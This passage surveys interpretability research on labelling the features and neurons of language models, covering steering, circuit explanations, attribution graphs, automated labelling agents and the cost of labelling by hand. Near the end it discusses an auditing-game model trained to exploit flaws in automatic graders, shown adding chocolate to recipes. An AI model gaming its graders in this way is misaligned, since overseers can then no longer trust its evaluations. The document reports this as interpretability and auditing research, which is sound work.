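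Output-side labels did not always do better. On SAE features from the residual stream of GPT-2 small, exemplar labels scored about the same on the output test (44.1%) as the two alternatives (42.8% and 43.4%). The alternatives also describe a feature through tokens in the vocabulary, so they may struggle with features that track something else, such as a position in the text. The researchers also did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a developer would still have to find out whether to amplify or suppress the feature.

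Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features, and for another 23% the output-side label was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 36%, the labels described different things, although the researchers could see how the labels were related for most of these features, including 5635. An exemplar label can therefore be quite accurate and still a poor guide to an intervention.

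Output-side labels can also cover features that a search of exemplar labels would miss because they have no exemplars. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated on the text used to collect exemplars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-side evidence to write new inputs, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried from the residual stream but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers.

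### AxBench and the replies

Even if a label leads to the right feature, steering with that feature may not be the best way to change the model. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, found that simple baselines did better than SAEs. This was a serious setback for SAE steering, since one of its main attractions was that a developer could look up a concept in a ready-made dictionary and turn it up or down.

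One reply is that researchers had been picking the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which proposed the input score described earlier, also proposed an output score, which measures how well the top tokens in a feature's vocabulary projection match the feature's effect on the generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Few features score highly on both. This fits the results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, since a developer going by exemplars would tend to pick features that mostly register what is in the input. The experiments used only Gemma-2 models and steered with one residual-stream feature at a time.

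Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* and reported that SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. The original comparison had therefore underrated the features, partly because of how it selected and labelled them.

But supervision requires someone to specify the concept in advance, and a developer who can do that could often fine-tune the model instead. The result is less useful to a developer who wants to browse existing labels for something to change. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that when they used only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, the features had a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels. That finding is more encouraging for a developer who wants to browse.

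Better statistics on when features activate may not be enough to choose which ones to steer with. A common method ranks features by how strongly their activations correlate with the desired behaviour and steers with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this selection was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. An SAE sometimes splits one concept among several features with similar directions, and the ranking can leave out some that would work about as well.

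### Do labels predict the effect of steering?

Results from 2026 are mixed. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's soup experiment, one of the three features, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", did not have the effect its label suggested. Before steering, Qwen included a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at the highest strength Qwen gave none. At half that strength, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

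They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2 2B, where suppressing a feature about disclaimers made the model speak as a collective "we". The loss of disclaimers could be predicted from the label, but the new voice could not, because the exemplars came from the feature's ordinary range of activation and steering took the model outside it. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent example, but by the time steering was strong enough to change the model's style, it had already degraded the text, so it is hard to know how common such switches are.

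In other models, the inputs that activate a feature are a good guide to its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests this in a model that plans a car's path from images. The researchers edited the images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which SAE features responded. They then amplified those features on the unedited images. Features that had responded more strongly to an edit also tended to produce more braking when amplified. Input-side labels may be more useful in driving models than in chatbots, because a pedestrian in the road has a fairly obvious consequence for a driver, while a mention of politics can lead to almost any sentence.

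It also matters whether stronger steering reliably produces a stronger effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions by steering with each feature at three strengths. On average, the selected features responded most clearly to stronger steering. But the effect rose at each step in only 51.8% of the 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. A developer who tests one strength on a few prompts could easily misjudge what a feature will do at other strengths or on other prompts.

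Some of what a developer needs to know may be easier to predict without the label. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how close a feature's direction lies to others in the SAE's dictionary partly predicted how strongly they had to steer it to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation was up to 0.546 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, this closeness predicted whether a feature would respond at all, but not which of the responsive features would need the strongest steering.

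*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) similarly uses easily computed statistics about each feature to predict how large the side effects of steering with it will be. The predictions were better than simpler ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature activates, but they were weaker for Gemma-2 2B than for the other three models, and the main experiments used a single steering strength. Such statistics could help a developer discard unpromising features before steering with any of them. However, they don't indicate which concept a feature will promote, so the developer would still need output-side labels to choose among the rest.

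## Using labels to explain behaviour

An engineer may know that parts labelled "neighbourhood names", "low income" and "refuse" were all active when a network refused a loan application. To explain the refusal, the engineer also needs to know which parts influenced which others, in which direction and how strongly.

### A circuit explained by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out such an explanation for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the task, which they called indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the indirect object higher than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. They tried to explain the gap between the two scores, which averaged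 3.56.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but along one connection they replaced a head's output with what it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, the connection had carried information that the model needed. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those. In total, they identified 26 heads in seven groups.

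| Group | Acts at | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
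| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | varies | do the copying if the name movers are off |

The researchers tested the labels as well as the connections. If name movers copy names, feeding one a name should raise that name's score. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

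But the label "copies names" can't explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", since both are names. The preference comes from two signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, one carrying the name "John" and the other carrying the position where "John" first appeared. The position signal makes the name movers avoid that position whatever name stands there. Wang and colleagues used altered sentences to separate the two signals and found that the position signal had the larger effect.

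To test whether the account was complete, they then measured the average gap between the scores with the circuit alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap was still about 3.1, or 87% of the whole model's gap.

A circuit can pass this test and still be missing important parts. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads did the copying instead. An account without the backups would reproduce the normal behaviour and wrongly predict that the model fails without its name movers. So the researchers also required that the circuit and the model stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, this number should be small:

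$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

There are too many sets to test them all. Randomly chosen sets and whole groups gave small values. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found values of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour being explained. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

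This circuit is the best known in the field, but it explains only how the model handles one kind of sentence, and only the part done by attention heads. The researchers left the feed-forward layers running throughout, and the model could not do the task without those after the first.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs on other text. Anthropic's method uses smaller parts and maps how they influenced one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers do to activations instead of rewriting the activations themselves. Each of its features takes input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model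 whose features people can label.

The copy is rough, and its errors compound from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded prompts where the original was very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at each layer so that the output matches exactly, and fix the attention weights at their values in the original model.

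The resulting **attribution graph** has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the candidate output tokens. An edge gives the direct influence of a source *s* on a target *t*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct routes from it to the target. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it activates. For instance, a source with activation 4 adds 2 to the target's input if the weight is 0.5 and subtracts 1 if the weight is −0.25.

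Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then take an hour or two to group features with related meanings and similar roles into **supernodes**, each with one shared label.

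*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answers "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have recalled a similar sentence from its training data, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features labelled "say Austin", which promote the word "Austin". On another path, features for the word "capital" activated a group of features labelled "say a capital", which also activated the "say Austin" features. A shortcut linked "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to have used both the route through "Texas" and the shortcut at once.

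The researchers checked the graph against Claude itself by setting each supernode to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude answer with something that wasn't a capital.

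They also replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues describe such examples as success cases. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

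One gap comes from fixing the attention weights. An edge can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why attention went to the word it came from. In the indirect object circuit, this is most of what needs explaining. A graph of the Mary and John sentence would show "Mary" reaching the output, but would leave out the reason for that answer, which is the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend.

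Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

### Having language models label the graphs

Sorting and labelling features by hand is the slowest step, and several studies from 2026 use language models to do it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *ADAG*, using neurons as the nodes. They argue that exemplars and vocabulary projections are too local because both methods describe a neuron at the token where it fires. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens became less and less adequate for explaining why a neuron had fired.

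ADAG instead describes each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers. If *m* is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the input token at position *i* and $\ell_j$ the score of candidate output *j*, then

$$\text{input attribution}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output contribution}_j = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

The input attributions estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output contributions estimate how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. Two neurons go into the same supernode if their input attributions and output contributions are both similar. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects go into different supernodes, because their effects would partly cancel if someone steered them together.

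One language model then writes up to 20 candidate descriptions of each list, and another tries to predict the numbers from each description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On eight supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's:

| Average correlation | Expert | Language model |
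|---|---|---|
| Input attributions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contributions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because its descriptions were the best of 20 by the same measure that decided the result. The averages also hide a weak result for the inputs of the "say Austin" supernode, where the language model scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665.

ADAG found groups whose effects mostly matched their labels when it was run from start to finish on questions about state capitals. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" instead. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These results agree with the earlier manual analysis, although using one label for both the city and the state makes the step from one to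 the other harder to see.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a much simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five exemplars and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It proposes supernodes from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features to them in batches, and then merges or drops supernodes. This costs around 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

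Supernodes formed by GPT-5 mini were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to a given supernode. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human supernodes and 80.8% for automatic ones of similar size. Part of that advantage may arise because GPT-5 mini formed its supernodes by reading feature descriptions, and the test used such descriptions too. In a second test, where the model had to pick out texts that activated the supernode, the scores were almost the same (81.8% and 81.7%).

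The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Switching these supernodes off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

Patel and colleagues say that their method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. It therefore produces a well-organised list of labels, and the reader still has to work out the explanation from the connections. They see the method mainly as a way to find graphs worth a closer look. An automatic filter chose ten graphs from 1,000 made from Wikipedia sentences, and two of the ten proved interesting. In one, river features were active as Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", though the prompt mentioned no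 water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

### Agents that run experiments

A person explaining a circuit would also test ideas along the way. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that does this one component at a time. HyVE inspects the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code that intervenes on the component to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

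The test uses 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting tokens or sorting a list, so the right answers are known. Their circuits have 163 components in total. The agent is given examples of inputs and outputs, and has to choose one of five role categories for each component, describe the component's role in words, and say what the whole circuit does.

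| Model running the agent | Role category | Role description (0–1) | Whole task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores look good partly because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so always choosing that category would score 44%. The written descriptions, which are closer to real labels, were much less accurate.

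In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three stronger models almost always based their first ideas on what they had observed, but they had trouble testing those ideas. Although GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim.

They also tried the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers that Llama-3-8B had learned in training. Claude described eight of its ten components correctly and the other two partly correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got seven of the ten wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but good results on artificial circuits may not carry over to learned ones.

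Khan and colleagues left the indirect object task out of their benchmark because the agents might already know the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads in the task's circuit and their roles without running any experiments. A model that rediscovers a famous circuit may therefore be partly remembering it, though Claude did not rely on memory alone, since its explanations became much worse when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

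### Where composition breaks

An explanation built from labels can fail because some of the labels are wrong. If each label has a probability *p* of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of *n* labels is entirely right with probability $p^n$. With *p* = 0.9, that is 59% for five labels and 35% for ten. The real figure could be higher, since labels from the same model may tend to be wrong together. An error on a minor path may also do little harm. Still, accuracy that is good enough for searching labels can be too low for explaining a decision.

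A label can also be right on one prompt and wrong on another. Induction heads got their name from continuing repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they promote "B". In the indirect object circuit they have the same attention pattern, but later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". The backup name movers are harder to label because what they do depends on whether other heads are working.

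Earlier researchers studying the same task had labelled a head in another model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may be accurate for the original prompts, but it would mislead anyone who used it to explain the model's behaviour on other text.

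Grouping parts under one label can hide differences between them. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads, reasoning that the output should barely change if both heads do the same job. They scored each grouping by whether heads resembled members of their own group more than members of other groups. Human experts' groups for the indirect object circuit scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. For a circuit that answers questions about coloured objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02, so heads with the same label were not reliably interchangeable.

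Suppose, though, that every label is right on the prompt in question. The labels may still not determine what the model does. Take two parts, correctly labelled "a city in Texas" and "a question about a capital", each with activation 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. They both feed a "say Austin" part that activates when

$$a_1 + a_2 > \theta$$

If θ is 1.5, the model outputs "Austin" only when both concepts are present. If θ is 0.5, any mention of a city in Texas is enough. The three labels are the same in both cases. The strength of each effect also matters. Name movers raise the score of "Mary" and negative name movers lower it, but the labels alone don't show which effect is larger.

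ADAG provides a real example. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user with five leftover pills asks which to take next, and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all. The normal rate of harmful answers was 28%. They then switched off or doubled each of several groups of neurons:

| Label of the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
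| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests. The label "medication safety deflection" suggests that this group also protects the user, yet switching it off eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The labels describe each group's effect on the first word of the reply, and they may be accurate about that, but the harm depends on the whole reply and on how the rest of the network responds to the change.

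### What an explanation should predict

A good explanation should let someone predict new facts about the model from the labels and connections alone. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%), so the added length was not the cause.

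The prediction was right about the direction of the change but not about its size. Taken literally, the circuit's procedure would remove every repeated name and leave no answer, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences, and that someone could have thought of the sentences without knowing about the circuit.

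An explanation should also predict which ordinary prompts the model will get wrong. GPT-2 small does not always do as well on indirect object prompts as it did for Wang and colleagues. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own set, though the two studies may have scored answers differently. A complete account of how the model finds the right name must be able to tell those failures from the successes.

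Predictions about interventions are harder to get right by luck, especially when they concern several parts at once. Predictions about single parts are not enough, because backups can take over when a part is removed, as happens with the name movers. A prediction should include the size and direction of the effect and the kinds of prompt on which it holds.

Such predictions need to be compared with what people could predict without the explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the whole task as often as HyVE did with the same model (76.7%), although it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four. The examples of inputs and outputs were enough to identify the task. Similarly, a bank employee who has read a few hundred decisions may predict most refusals without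 knowing anything about the network. The labels explain more if they also let the employee predict which refusals would be reversed if only the neighbourhood changed.

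## Why people cannot label the parts by hand

Explaining even one decision can require accurate labels for many parts. In 2023, OpenAI found that people still wrote better labels than language models did for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but it used GPT-4 anyway because inspecting neurons by hand "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The total work depends on how long each label takes, which varies enormously with how sure the labeller wants to be.

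### What one label costs

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers understood this at first glance from photographs that activated the neurons and from images generated to activate them as strongly as possible. They expected a full study to take a week, but it took months.

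Much of the work went into ruling out other labels. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons showed clocks, so "clocks" might have been the right label. The researchers traced which features of each photograph had activated the neuron, and found that it was responding to the curves. They also drew curves of varying radius, orientation, fill and colour. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

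To check the weaker activations too, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs from across one neuron's range without seeing how strongly each had activated it. He marked each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or no curve. After hundreds of photographs he began to see afterimages, and could not tell whether a faint curve was there. Many photographs that had activated the neuron, but that he had not marked as curves, turned out to contain subtle ones, so the neuron seems to have detected these better than he did.

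Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, needed a quicker method to compare typical SAE features with typical neurons. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of both in a blind test. To avoid judging parts only by their strongest activations, they divided each part's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored the sampled intervals separately. The score reflected how confident Jermyn was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the part promoted.

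The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. A labeller still spends time on such a neuron without producing a label.

Bricken and colleagues called this approach "labor intensive". Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 parts, or about 2.5 of a possible 11 per part. Those 162 parts were less than 4% of the features and neurons in a model with only one layer.

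Attribution graphs take even longer to interpret. In March 2025, Anthropic said it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits it found, even on prompts of only tens of words. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, put the time at about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader, and note that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features.

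A graph usually explains the choice of a single token. If every token in a 1,000-token answer needed its own graph, at two hours each, the answer would take 2,000 hours to explain, or about one working year. The actual time would be lower, because many tokens are easy to predict and the same features would keep coming up, but even a tenth of it would be five weeks of work.

The work may not carry over to other prompts, either. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general, according to the 2025 review on Neuronpedia. By then, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site. At one to two hours each, annotating all of them would take one person three and a half to seven years of full-time work.

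### The whole network

Suppose that labelling a part takes five minutes. That is enough time to read some exemplars, write a phrase and perhaps try a few test sentences, but not to do anything like the curve study. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, then

$$\text{person-years} = \frac{\text{parts} \times 5}{60 \times 2000} = \frac{\text{parts}}{24{,}000}$$

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2024, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Labelling both poles of each neuron doubles the work.

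SAEs and transcoders add far more parts to label. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a dictionary of 589,824 features for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. That is 16 times the model's 36,864 neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features.

| Parts to label | Number | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 3,072 | 1.5 |
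| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 25,600 | 13 |
| Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 458,752 | 38,229 | 19 |
| Neuron poles in the same Llama model | 917,504 | 76,459 | 38 |
| Goodfire's features for GPT-2 small | 589,824 | 49,152 | 25 |
| Features for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,250 |

The five minutes per part is an assumption, and the totals change in proportion to it. At 30 seconds a part, labelling the Claude features would take 125 person-years. If the curve study took one person three months, or about 500 hours, which is probably an underestimate, then each neuron took 50 hours. At that rate, labelling the neurons in GPT-2 XL would take 7,680 person-years.

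A large company could have paid people for the thirteen person-years of work needed to write rough labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The amount of work is a much stronger objection to hand-labelling SAE features, which EleutherAI describes as "an intractable problem of scale to human labelers". It estimated that automatic labels for 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost a few thousand dollars. At five minutes per feature, people would need more than 60 person-years to label them.

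These totals also leave out the connections between parts. Ignoring normalisation, the direct connection from a neuron *j* to a neuron *k* in a later layer has strength $u_j \cdot w_k$, which compares the vector that *j* adds with the direction that activates *k*. The number of such pairs in GPT-2 XL is

$$\frac{48 \times 47}{2} \times 6400^2 \approx 46 \text{ billion}$$

Most of these connections are probably negligible. But if just one in 10,000 deserved five minutes of study, they would take about 190 person-years, 15 times as long as the neurons. That estimate leaves out everything that passes through the attention heads. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues asked what researchers might see if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. That would not be enough time to label even GPT-2 XL's neurons roughly.

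### Problems that more people would not solve

Hiring more people would shorten the wait, but they would sometimes disagree, as MILAN's crowd workers did. One remedy is to ask several people about each part and take the majority answer. If each person judges independently whether a label fits and is right 70% of the time, a majority of three people would be right 78% of the time, and it would take nine people to reach 90%. That would increase the total working time per part from five minutes to 45.

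Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, warn that crowdsourced ratings can be too noisy to give reliable results. Their Bayesian method for combining several ratings of the same label needs only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy, which makes it cheaper to judge existing labels. Combining several people's answers is harder when they are writing the labels, because three different descriptions have no majority.

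Sometimes more than one label is reasonable. A neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They cite it as an example of how subjective interpretability can be. Bricken and colleagues used a single rater, so we cannot tell how far a second person would have agreed with their scores.

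Some parts need a labeller with specialist knowledge. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for DNA sequences that also activates on part of the prefix in "5'-TCT". The 5' marks one end of the DNA strand, and a labeller who did not know this might dismiss the activation as noise. Another feature activates on the first byte that computers use to store most Hebrew characters and predicts the bytes that complete them. Even a labeller who reads Hebrew would need to know about text encoding to label it. If a one-layer model has features like these, larger models presumably have parts for many more subjects than any one labeller knows.

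Other parts are difficult to label because they are far from the input. Lindsey and colleagues found that paths through their graphs usually begin with features for words in the prompt and end with features that promote or suppress particular tokens. The more abstract features tend to lie in between, and their exemplars need not share a word. Features near the output can also be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, one late feature makes the model less likely to say "Austin" when it is a likely next word. A person who read only the feature's exemplars could easily label it "say Austin".

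There is less evidence that labelling gets steadily harder with depth. OpenAI found that its labelling method worked poorly on larger models and suggested that the later layers of those models might be harder to explain. But GPT-4 wrote the labels, and people may not have trouble with the same layers.

Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that each language model may need its own catalogue of features, so even a complete set of labels for one model might not apply to another. Anthropic's researchers also thought that finding all the features in one model might take more computing power than training it did.

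Some labels could probably be reused. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a second one-layer model and found close counterparts to their features for DNA and Hebrew (correlation 0.92 for both) and for base64, a way of writing binary data as text (0.85). But these were among the clearest features they found, and someone would have to check each match before copying the label.

Further training can also make a label incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues studied the auditing game's model, which exploits flaws in automatic graders. In ordinary text, one feature activated almost only on mentions of a fictional study about those flaws. The researchers then formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an AI assistant, and the feature activated on all of them. Without that formatting, it activated on only one. A label based on ordinary text would have missed that the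 feature was active whenever the model acted as an assistant.

### What people choose to label

People can label only a small fraction of the parts, and they often have good reasons for choosing easy ones. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because artificial curves are simple to generate. These neurons are also only a few layers from the input, so the researchers could follow their connections back to the image. Wang and colleagues similarly limited their work to one kind of sentence in a small model.

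Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes finding circuits look easier than it is. They call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Attempts to explain arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

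Choosing a task introduces another bias, because people decide which inputs belong together. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues showing that a circuit can closely approximate a model's average performance on a task but poorly approximate its behaviour on individual examples. The model may not treat all those examples as one task.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample". In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" activate before the second line begins, and changing them changes how the model writes the line. This is good evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme, but someone who knew only this example might assume it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may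 not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

Researchers also tend to leave out parts that seem dull. On addition problems, many active features indicate only that the text is about numbers, and many others just make the model more likely to output a number. Lindsey and colleagues say a large fraction of the features active on a typical prompt play basic roles like these. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model chooses the right number, so published accounts cover them only briefly.

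For these reasons, people's success rate at labelling parts in case studies is a poor guide to the share they could label in a whole network. Bricken and colleagues' ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0, are a better guide because they were meant to cover typical parts.

### Labelling only the parts that matter

People may not need to label the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that for some audits it might be enough to describe the components that a model uses when it behaves in a worrying way. For example, a person who spent five minutes reading about each of the 67 features in SHIFT would finish in less than six hours.

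But SHIFT started with a known task and a set of inputs on which to measure each feature's effect, so it would miss a part that matters only on other inputs. Gradients also only estimate each part's effect, and even an exact measurement can miss parts like the backup name movers. In some attribution graphs, so much of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can label, that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

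It is not always clear what "matter" should mean, either. The model trained to exploit flawed graders had learned to add chocolate to recipes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features related to the graders' flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features that were active in recipes without chocolate, such as ones about herbs. Yet when the researchers pushed the grader features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables".

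An auditor who labelled only the strongest contributors might find harmless cooking features and miss the grader features. Labelling only the grader features would leave out most of the reason for the answer. The auditor would have to look at more of the graph than either group to know that both were worth reading about.

The difficulty is greatest when nobody has a particular behaviour in mind. When Patel and colleagues searched Wikipedia sentences, people read only ten of the 1,000 graphs. Annotating all of them by hand would have taken one person six months to a year of working time. The researchers could limit themselves to ten because language models had already labelled and rated every graph. Nobody checked how many of the other 990 were interesting.

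## How language models take over the labelling

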